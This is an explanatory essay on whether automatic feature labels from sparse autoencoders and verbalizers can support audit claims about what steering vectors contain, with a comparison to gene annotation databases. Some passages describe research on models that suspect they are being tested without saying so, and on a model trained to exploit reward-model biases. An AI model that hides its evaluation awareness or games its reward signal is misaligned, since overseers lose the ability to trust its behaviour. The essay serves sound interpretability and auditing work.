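# How far automatic feature labels can support claims about what a steering vector contains

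## Steering vectors, features and the claims an audit makes

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's internal activations as it produces text, to change how it behaves. It can make a model more truthful or less prone to flattery, for example, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. A vector meant for one purpose may also encode other things, and auditors can't tell what they are from its raw numbers. Instead, they break the vector into smaller pieces called features and read a short description of each, which another language model has usually written. Safety arguments already rely on this method. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, for example, uses it to argue that the vectors Anthropic used to suppress the model's awareness of being tested were unlikely to also encode good or bad behavior.

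### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes that list through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point along the way are called activations.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes how the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, share these numbers. Each layer takes a linear function of the current list (called reading), works on the result, and adds its output to the list (called writing). Since layers only add to the list, at any depth it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

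The additive design makes steering possible. A researcher can add a vector to the stream just as a layer does, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. The added vector tends to persist unless a later layer removes it. Individual coordinates have no special standing, because rotating the whole space, together with the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little point in asking what the 512th number of a steering vector means, and any meaning in the stream is probably in directions instead.

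That idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation on a text $x$, each $w_j$ is the direction for one property (examples include "is written in French" and "mentions a dog"), and $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly the text has that property. This decomposition remains a hypothesis, and some concepts seem to need more than one direction. For example, the days of the week appear to lie around a circle in several models. Most steering work assumes that the hypothesis holds well enough.

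### Making a vector and steering with it

The common recipe is the difference in means. Researchers collect one set of texts that show a behaviour and a contrasting set that do not, run the model over both, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A_+|}\sum_{a \in A_+} a \;-\; \frac{1}{|A_-|}\sum_{a \in A_-} a$$

$A_+$ and $A_-$ are the two collections of activations. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, take these activations from every token of the model's responses, while Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, take them only from the token that answers a multiple-choice question. Mayne and colleagues also average the differences between matched pairs, which gives the same vector as subtracting the averages if every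 text has a partner.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two other ways to make a steering vector. The first takes a single pair of prompts and subtracts the activations of one from those of the other. The second collects many such differences and takes their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Researchers can also train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of texts apart and use its weights as the vector. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), an automated pipeline generates the texts. It starts from the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite.

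Why average at all? *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that averaging washes out variation unrelated to the behaviour and leaves the direction that separates the two sets. But the subtraction keeps whatever separates them, wanted or not. Substituting the linear hypothesis into the formula makes this plain:

$$v \approx \sum_j \left(\bar\rho_j^{+} - \bar\rho_j^{-}\right) w_j$$

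$\bar\rho_j^{+}$ and $\bar\rho_j^{-}$ are the average strengths of property $j$ in the two sets, and the vector includes each property with a weight equal to the difference between these averages. If the honest examples happen to be longer than the dishonest ones, the vector includes length. If they contain less slang, it includes slang with a negative weight. Collecting more examples in the same way would not remove these differences, only measure them more precisely.

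Steering itself is one addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scales the vector to length one, so that coefficients are comparable across vectors, then adds it at a single layer and at every token of the prompt and the reply. A coefficient that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large makes the output nonsensical. A description of steering with a vector is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the token positions and the coefficient.

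### Sparse autoencoders, features and labels

Under the linear hypothesis, an activation is a sum of directions, but those directions still have to be identified. This is hard because networks seem to represent more properties than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. If they do, the directions must overlap, so no rotation of the space can give each property its own axis.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It works in two steps. The encoder decides which entries of the dictionary to use and how much of each:

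$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$x$ now stands for the activation. Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one entry, and the encoder takes the dot product of that row with $x$ and adds a bias from $b_{\text{enc}}$. The function $\sigma$ then sets low results to zero; in the simplest version it removes everything negative. What comes out is a very long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero and, in the usual designs, none below zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

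$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the decoder vector of entry $i$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while a penalty or a cap keeps the number of active entries low. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

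A feature here means one entry of such a dictionary. It consists of a direction (the decoder vector) and a rule for when it is active (the encoder's row, bias and threshold). Shi and colleagues prefer to call these entries latents, because researchers still hope to establish whether they match anything the model itself uses. The same caution applies when we call them features, since somebody chose how many entries the dictionary would have.

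A feature label is a short description of a feature, usually written by a language model after looking at the texts on which the feature is most active. One of the best-known features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, and weaker ones fall on other tourist attractions and similar bridges. Such a label describes the encoder half of the feature, which determines when the feature is active. Steering uses the decoder half, the direction along which activations are pushed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* separates the corresponding claims. Specificity means that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and influence on behaviour means that changing the feature's activation produces relevant output. Texts on which a feature is active are evidence for specificity, but showing influence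 requires an intervention.

A decomposition of a steering vector puts these pieces together:

$$v = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + r$$

The coefficients $c_i$ measure how much of each feature the vector contains, and $r$ is the remainder that the chosen features do not cover. Several methods exist for computing the coefficients, and they can give different values. Whichever method they use, auditors rank the features by coefficient size and read the labels from the top.

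Genomics is a useful comparison because biologists have faced a similar problem for decades. Their experiments produce lists of perhaps several hundred genes, which they interpret using database entries, many of them written by software. The two literatures developed separately, so the comparison is mostly an analogy, and it fails in places (a gene is a physical thing, unlike a dictionary entry).

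### Three claims of increasing strength

In an invented example, a team builds an "honesty" vector from honest and dishonest answers, scales it to length one and decomposes it into features. The three features with the largest coefficients are labeled *honesty* (0.5), *formal tone* (0.3) and *legal text* (0.2). What can the team conclude from these results?

The most modest conclusion is a presence claim, such as "the vector contains honesty". For this to hold, the coefficient of 0.5 has to come from the vector and not from a quirk of the decomposition, and the label has to describe the feature correctly. The second condition is harder to establish. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of a feature, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature labeled *honesty* may likewise be active on essays about honesty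 and have little to do with whether the model tells the truth. Still, the team has only one feature to examine. It can read more of the texts that activate the feature, including those that do so weakly, and look for honest passages on which the feature is inactive.

An absence claim is the stronger claim that the vector contains nothing else of concern. It needs more support than the harmless-looking labels *formal tone* and *legal text*. If the three directions are at right angles (real ones overlap, so this is rough), they account for 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 of the vector's squared length. The other 62% is spread over smaller features whose labels nobody has read, plus a remainder that has no labels. The top labels must also meet a higher standard. For the presence claim, *honesty* only had to be true of its feature, but here *legal text* must leave out nothing that matters, and a feature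 that is active on contracts might also be active on threats. The dictionary also has no entry for some concepts, and no list of labels can show those, so an absence claim needs a better dictionary than a presence claim does.

The third sort is an effect claim, that steering with the vector will do Y and not Z. The team might predict that the steered model will admit its mistakes more often (Y) and will not start refusing ordinary requests (Z). Even a perfect inventory of the vector would not settle this, because it describes only what goes into one layer, and all the later layers process that input, mostly in nonlinear ways, before the model produces any behaviour. A small component may cause a large change, and a large one may do nothing if no later layer uses it. The effect also depends on the coefficient and the prompts. Braun (2026) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering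 Vectors in Language Models* that a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual inputs.

This ordering applies to someone who reasons from labels. A team could also skip the decomposition, steer the model and measure what happens, which would be better evidence than any label for the prompts and behaviours it tests. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on a six-level scale, make a similar reservation about their own levels. They say the levels differ in the evidence they call for but do not form a chain of logical implications. The scale runs from "the feature is statistically encoded in the activations", through recovery of its direction and successful intervention, up to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Labels would be most valuable near the top of that scale, because people read them to learn about a Z that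 nobody thought to measure, but the evidence used to write them is mostly near the bottom.

### Three ways for things to go wrong

An audit can reveal problems in the vector, the decomposition or the model's behaviour, and it helps to have a separate term for each.

An unintended component is something the vector contains although its makers did not want it there. If the honest answers in the example came largely from court testimony and the dishonest ones from online chat, the vector also contains legal text, because the difference in means includes any average difference between the two sets. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built emotion vectors by averaging activations over stories about each emotion and subtracting the average across emotions. They found that confounds unrelated to emotion could influence the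 model's activation along these vectors. To reduce this, they removed the directions that dominate emotionally neutral text, but they say that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

A spurious component is one that the audit lists but the vector does not contain. Suppose court testimony played no part, and the honest answers merely contained less slang. The vector then points away from slang. A standard SAE cannot give a feature a negative activation, so the slang feature gets a zero. But if the decoder vector for *legal text* points roughly opposite to the one for slang, the steering vector will line up with *legal text*, and that feature will appear on the list. Mayne and colleagues describe this mechanism. The entry for *honesty* might be spurious too, so spurious components can cause false reassurance as easily as false alarm.

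An off-target effect is a change in behaviour other than the one the steering was meant to produce. Ong and colleagues make the same distinction between a vector's effect on its intended behaviour and its "cross-effects" on all others. For example, a steered model might answer a question about dinner in the style of a contract, an off-target effect that anyone can observe without a feature dictionary.

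These claims are easy to conflate. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite a "happiness" vector that made a model comply with harmful requests, and they take such side effects as a sign that a single direction often combines several concepts. That may be right, but happiness alone might also make a model more agreeable. The vector would then have an off-target effect without an unintended component, and even a perfect decomposition would show the auditor only one feature with an innocent label. An unintended component may also have no measurable effect at the coefficient in use. For example, an honesty vector may contain a legal-text component that starts to affect the model's behavior only when someone doubles the coefficient.

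## How an automatic feature label is written and scored

A language model would normally write the label *legal text* in the honesty example from a small sample of passages. The model is not given the steering vector or the feature's direction. A large dictionary can have millions of features, so nobody reads most of the labels until they come up in an audit. The only evidence of a label's quality is then likely to be an automatic score.

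### From passages to a label

Researchers cut a large collection of text into short passages, run the model on them, and feed the activations from one layer to the SAE's encoder. This gives a number for every feature at every token. For each feature, they pick passages on which it is active, mark the tokens where its number is high, and put the passages into a prompt for a second language model, the explainer. They ask the explainer what the marked tokens have in common. Its answer, usually a phrase or a sentence, becomes the label.

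Suppose the *legal text* feature is actually active on indemnity clauses, and the explainer's prompt contains ten of them, from leases and software licences. The labels "indemnity clauses", "contract language" and "legal text" would all fit these passages. Ruling out the broader labels would require a legal passage on which the feature is inactive, and a prompt made only of activating passages has none. The same feature might also be weakly active on threats. If the researchers chose the passages with the highest activations, the prompt would leave out the threats, so a label can be too broad in one respect and too narrow in another.

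Sampling a feature's top-activating examples is still common. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor that reads a model's activations before the model acts and estimates whether it needs an outside tool, such as a database lookup. They had a language model summarise the top-activating examples of a few selected features into short descriptions. A simple classifier on the raw activations predicted the need for a tool better than their version built on SAE features. They kept the SAE version because people can inspect its features, so they gave up some accuracy partly for the labels.

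Some newer pipelines also use steered output to write labels, because activating passages alone are no evidence that a feature influences behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work with the model's own neurons instead of SAE features. They choose neurons using the automatic description, the top-activating passages and a separate readout called the J-lens, so that the choice reflects both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output.

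### What the scores measure

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the scoring method that later work followed in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. To score a label, they gave it to a second copy of GPT-4 along with a passage and asked it to predict the neuron's activation at each token, a step called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A little over a thousand of the labels scored at least 0.8.

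Simulation takes a lot of compute because a model has to produce a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) proposed two tests that need less, since they only require yes-or-no answers. In detection, a judge model reads the label and several passages and decides which passages match, and researchers compare its answers with the feature's actual activity. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether every marked word fits the label. One example in the fuzzing prompt uses a label about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The correct answer is yes for a passage with "tight end" marked, and no for a passage about coaches with "about" and "men" marked. A label such as "sports news" could do well at detection and badly at fuzzing, because it fits the right passages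 but doesn't identify the right words.

Both tests are still in use. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes writing labels in a structured language instead of free prose, applies them with 50 activating and 50 random passages of 32 tokens each. The activating passages come from ten bands of activation strength, so that weaker activations are included. The procedure follows the implementation of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The paper also uses four scores by Puri and colleagues (2025). Clarity is high if text written to match the label activates the feature. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on natural text that contains the concept than on text that does not. Purity is high if the strongest activations fall only on the concept. The fourth score, faithfulness, involves steering.

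The detection score starts from the feature's activity and tests whether the label predicts it, while the responsiveness score starts from the concept and tests whether the feature responds to it. The difference between the two is very large for rare features.

### A label that scores 92.5%

Take a feature that is active on 0.1% of passages. Its label fits 90% of those passages and 5% of all the others. In 100,000 passages of ordinary text, the counts are:

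| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Label does not fit | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

A balanced test has equal numbers of active and inactive passages. The label is right about 90% of the active ones and 95% of the inactive ones, so it scores 92.5%. But ordinary text has 999 inactive passages for every active one, and among the passages that fit the label the feature is active on only

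$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{fits}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.8\%$$

When the feature is active, the passage fits the label nine times out of ten, compared with about one time in twenty for a random passage. But the label *legal text* does not show that this is the model's feature for legal text, because the feature is active on only 1.8% of legal passages. If we used it to detect legal text, its balanced score would be 50.9%, where chance is 50%, even though it would correctly ignore nearly all other passages.

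In an audit, a label that is broader than its feature weakens absence claims more than presence claims. A vector that contains the feature may contain something much narrower than the label suggests, perhaps only indemnity clauses, but that error is often tolerable. For an absence claim, a coefficient of zero on one feature labelled *threats* would rule out only a small part of what the word covers. In the example, 56 features that are never active on the same passage could all have the same label and all score 92.5%.

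The balanced score also barely changes when a label improves in this respect. For half of the matching passages to activate the feature, the label's false matches would have to fall from 5% of inactive passages to about 0.09%, which would raise its score only from 92.5% to just under 95%. A test with 50 random passages would not reliably reveal the problem either. A label with a false-match rate of 1% would produce no false matches in such a test about 60% of the time, even though only 8% of the passages that fit it in ordinary text would activate the feature. Some researchers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the judge ranks a random activating passage above a random inactive one. AUC has the same weakness because it does not depend on how common the two kinds of passage are.

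The numbers in this example are invented. A narrower label would have fewer false matches. Researchers could check for false matches by running the judge on many thousands of ordinary passages, which takes more computation, or by choosing inactive passages that closely resemble the active ones.

### Testing labels on harder passages

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels of GPT-2 XL neurons. They read each label strictly, as a claim that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. They then checked it on texts that do and do not refer to the concept, which can reveal both failures to activate and activations on unrelated texts. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. A separate test, which intervened on the neurons, found that the neurons had little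 or no causal role in how the model handled the concept. The explainer and the neurons are both a poor guide to a 2026 dictionary. But a claim that something is absent needs roughly this strict reading, and simulation scores had not revealed how far the labels fell short of it.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026) provide more favourable evidence in *SAEScientist-Bench*. They asked AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. The agents wrote their own test passages and compared candidates. The researchers then measured how well each chosen feature separated texts that express the concept from unrelated texts and from "hard negatives", which are texts easily mistaken for expressing it. For the Portuguese language, a hard negative is an English text about Portuguese. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100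 is perfect separation, features chosen by experts scored 98.92 and the best agent's choices scored 92.91.

Some features follow a concept closely, even in the backward direction and against hard negatives. But Tan and colleagues started from a concept and searched a dictionary of 131,072 features for a match. An auditor has to take whichever features the decomposition returns, and there is no reason to expect the average one to follow a concept as closely as the best match in the dictionary. The agents also often misread their own measurements, which matters if similar agents write or check the labels.

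The title of Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, refers to a less clean feature. They repeated the main experiments of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with publicly available SAEs. They could extract features and steer with them, but steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. Some features were active in unexpected places, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart.

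"Coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters but are unrelated in meaning, so the feature may partly follow spelling. A label could leave out coffins if the explainer reads only the strongest activations and those are all about coffee. Ronge and colleagues also point out that the number of features is fixed in advance and that nothing limits how similar two features may be, so two labels can each make sense without a clear boundary between their features. Their study covers one model with eight billion parameters, and they had to assume that its features are broadly like those in Anthropic's models, which they could not examine. The study is evidence that such failures occur, but it does not measure how often.

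High scores can come from an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions of those models with random weights. They labelled and scored the features from both with the same automatic method. The two sets of scores were similar, and this held across model sizes and layers.

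A feature of a random network can have a good label even though the network has not learned the concept, because its activations still depend on the input tokens. The feature can be active on one particular word, such as "contract", and a label that names the word will then predict its activations well. That label is correct, but it describes a regularity in the text. The labels of trained models can still be true, but a high score alone is no evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it. Anyone who argues for either from label scores should at least show that the scores are higher than those from a randomised copy of the model.

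### How stable the scores are

An auditor usually wants to know about one particular feature, and there the scores turn out to be least dependable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features per experiment in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They varied the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the label, one at a time. For each variation they calculated how much of the variance in scores came from stable differences between features:

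$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC (intraclass correlation) near 1 means a feature keeps its score, relative to the others, when the conditions change. Values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the random draw changed, the ICC for detection was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and for simulation it was around zero on both. The ten features with the best detection scores in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. Rewording the label had little effect on detection and simulation scores, with ICCs between 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing still had poor ICCs after rewording, at 0.24 and 0.27, so its scores seem to depend on a label's phrasing as well as its meaning.

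Low ICCs can overstate the problem. If all the labels were about equally good, there would be little variance between features, and even modest noise would bring the ICC close to zero. A feature may also deserve different scores on different collections, for example if it is active mainly on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a weak explanation, and a fresh draw from the same collection should not change the score a feature deserves.

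The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, which may be why the instability is easy to overlook. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance. The label in the invented example would have scored 0.925, so many real labels must be much worse, though a larger model with a better dictionary may well do better. Comparing the texts of the labels doesn't reveal the instability either, because labels from different runs remained similar in meaning while their scores changed. An auditor who sees a score of 0.9 next to *legal text* should ask whether a second draw would give a similar score.

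### Putting activations directly into words

Some newer tools don't use a dictionary. In these tools, a language model takes one activation as input and writes about it. An activation oracle answers a researcher's questions about the activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train oracles on activations for which they already know the answers, for example because an instruction in the prompt determined them. An activation verbalizer writes a description without being asked a question.

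Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a verbalizer without known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with one special token, and the researchers replace the embedding of that token with the activation $h$. It then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second part, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

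$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly.

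Plain copies of the model write nonsense about a middle-layer activation because they have never received one as an input. The researchers therefore first give them ordinary training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads passages that break off at a random point and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" there. This brings the variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers say that their prompt to Opus "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer learned its style from Opus's guesses about another model, which is a reason not to be too impressed when a description sounds like a plausible thought.

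The objective does not directly reward true statements, and the descriptions contain many false ones. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. As is typical, the verbalizer got the theme right but invented the detail. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

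The simplest check is to compare a description with the text that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because they were more often true. They also deleted single claims from a description to see whether the reconstruction got worse. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. To test whether the two parts had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

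The researchers also tested a description by using an edited version of it to steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet that rhymes with "grab it", and the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. In about half of the attempts, the model switched its rhyme to match the edit, sometimes with odd phrasing.

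Claims about what a model believes, such as that it suspects a test, are harder to check because no text contains the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at descriptions of 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which they treat as the noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing moved the rate in the expected direction. The researchers use these rates to compare conditions, not to measure how strongly the model believes something.

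Steering vectors are harder to describe and check than activations. A steering vector has no source text to compare a description with and no neighbouring tokens on which a claim could recur, so two of the most useful checks are unavailable. It is also usually a difference between activations, while the verbalizer was trained on activations themselves. An auditor could still test a description by reconstruction or steering, but reconstruction is noisy for single claims, and steering worked only about half the time in the rhyme experiment.

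A verbalizer is attractive because it can name things for which a dictionary has no entry. In one experiment, agents investigated a model trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, the system that grades answers during training. An SAE trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. Agents with the NLA could find the underlying cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some of the relevant knowledge. More generally, a verbalizer is a full language model and could infer things that the activation does not contain. This is much less of a risk with an SAE encoder, which is little more than a linear operation.

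Activation oracles have this problem too, and the question they are asked makes it worse by suggesting an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10% either way. In one test about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle produced an irrelevant explanation, that the phrase "C4YOURSELF" was meant to be memorable. The researchers recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes and using them to generate hypotheses that other methods can test.

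Anthropic has already used NLAs outside research, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use them in later audits to check whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. The company's wider interest in reading activations comes partly from the concern that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's text may catch fewer problems (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

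## What gene annotation databases show about stored labels

It is easier for an auditor to look up feature labels in a public catalogue such as Neuronpedia, or in someone else's paper, than to have a language model relabel every feature. But the auditor then sees each label without the passages it was based on. Biologists have relied on stored gene descriptions for more than two decades and have measured several ways in which those descriptions go wrong.

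### How a gene gets an annotation

The Gene Ontology (GO) is the standard database of what genes do. Its core is a controlled vocabulary of terms arranged from general to specific, so that "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" is a subtype of "transcription regulator activity". An annotation links one gene product, usually a protein, to one of these terms. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) tell users to read an annotation as a statement that the product has that function, in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. The terms cover what a molecule does, where in the cell it does it and which larger process it belongs to, so most proteins need several annotations.

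Human curators make some of the annotations. EMBL-EBI's *About GOA* gives the rules for curators at the European Bioinformatics Institute, which runs a very large annotation database. They read a paper in full, including the supplementary material, and choose the most specific term that the paper proves. Software produces far more annotations, and Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* describes three methods that produce most of these. The most comprehensive method matches a protein's sequence to a statistical signature for a group of related proteins and assigns the terms a curator has attached to that signature. The second translates keywords from other databases into GO terms, and the third copies experimental findings from a gene to its counterpart in a related species.

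Every annotation has an evidence code that records its kind of support. An experimental code such as "inferred from direct assay" means the cited paper reports a physical test of that gene or its product. "Inferred from electronic annotation" means software made the annotation and nobody reviewed it individually, and a user generally can't trace it to an experiment. Other codes cover authors' statements, curators' judgements, computational analyses with varying amounts of human input, and curator-reviewed inferences from a gene's evolutionary family tree.

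How much of the database is experimental depends heavily on what one counts. EMBL-EBI says that more than 99% of the annotations in its own database are electronic. *SPOT*, a model that predicts which substances a transport protein carries, started from about 44 million transport-related entries and kept only those with experimental evidence, which left 12,913 protein-term pairs.

The files that the GO project releases are smaller and have a higher proportion of experimental annotations. Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026), a notice about the June 2026 release, lists 14,736,040 annotations. Aleksander and colleagues counted 1,135,364 experimental ones in July 2025, which would be roughly 8% of that total, although the dates differ and their count leaves out the bare term "protein binding". Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) lists 8,883,119 annotations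 across 5,557 species. The June total is about two-thirds higher but covers only 171 species. The project reorganised its files between the two releases, so the two totals are probably not counts of the same things.

Human genes are much better annotated. In a comparison that Aleksander and colleagues cite, experimental annotations covered 68% of protein-coding genes, and reviewed inferences from evolutionary trees covered 82%. Feature labels mostly lack this kind of review, so nearly all of them would count as electronic annotations under GO's scheme.

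### Wrong annotations

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often stored annotations were wrong for 37 families of enzymes that biochemists had already studied in detail. Enzymes in the same family all perform the same reaction. The 37 families belong to six superfamilies, whose members share ancestry and some of their chemistry.

They checked 7,255 protein sequences that four public databases had assigned to these families. Each sequence had to match the known patterns of both the superfamily and the particular family, contain the parts of the protein that the reaction requires, and score above a cutoff set for that family. A sequence that failed at any step counted as misannotated. In a blind check against laboratory results that appeared after the initial analysis, the procedure had correctly classified 26 of 27 newly tested proteins.

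In Swiss-Prot, which curators maintain by hand, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, average rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the superfamilies, and for ten of the 37 families the rate exceeded 80% in at least one database. Among sequences from these families submitted to one large archive, the share that were misannotated rose from almost zero in 1993 to about 40% in 2005.

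These enzymes are harder to annotate than many proteins because close relatives perform different reactions, and Schnoes and colleagues warn against generalising to whole databases. Later laboratory work also found high rates of misannotation. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes activity tests on 122 proteins representing a single enzyme class. From these tests and sequence comparisons, the researchers inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in the class may be misannotated.

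These percentages don't carry over to feature labels, which come from a different process, but the kind of error is more informative. Of the misannotations that Schnoes and colleagues found in the archive, 85% were more specific than the evidence allowed. Typically, a sequence plainly belonged to a superfamily, but its entry named one particular reaction within it. Schnoes and colleagues recommend recording only the superfamily when the evidence supports nothing more specific.

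That works because GO's terms are nested. Anything with a specific function also has the more general one, so the broader annotation is always the weaker claim. Feature labels are different, because a label broader than its feature makes a claim of absence seem better supported than it is. A careful label would state separately what the feature is known to respond to and how much of the wider category anyone has tested.

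The Swiss-Prot result is more encouraging because it suggests that careful review makes labels more accurate. Millions of features are too many to review by hand, but if an audit depends on twenty labels, a person could check those twenty.

### Copied errors

One protein in the archive was labeled mandelate racemase, but its sequence fits a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Schnoes and colleagues found 11 other very similar sequences with the same wrong name. They thought one early mistake had probably been copied to later entries that resembled it, but they could not prove this because the archive does not record how each sequence got its annotation.

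Schnoes and colleagues also cite models of how such copying degrades a database. The idea is simple enough to write down. Suppose each new entry copies the annotation of a randomly chosen existing entry, and the copying itself introduces an error with probability $m$. If a share $c$ of the existing entries is correct, the new one is correct with probability $c(1-m)$. As the database grows from $N_0$ entries to $N$, the expected share of correct entries falls to about

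$$c_N \approx c_0 \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{m}$$

If 95% of entries are correct at the start and $m$ = 5%, about 67% are correct after the database grows a thousandfold. If every new entry had copied from the original set, about 90% would be correct, because errors would not build up through copies of copies. Real software copies from similar entries rather than random ones, so errors would cluster in particular families.

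Copying can also strip a correct description of its context. Some entries had the annotation "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which is the name of a sequence pattern that many related enzymes share. A person or program had reused the name without mentioning the pattern, so the annotation looks like it describes one enzyme with two functions, though no such enzyme exists in that superfamily. Corrections don't spread in the same way. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the misannotated entries, 96% still had the same annotation and only three had a corrected one.

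Error rates can also lose their context. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* (Ryan, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) gives an error rate of 18% to 49% for curated GO annotations, while Schnoes and colleagues report an estimate of up to 49% for computationally annotated sequences. Both could be right, since curators are involved in some of the computational codes, but they would lead readers to distrust different annotations.

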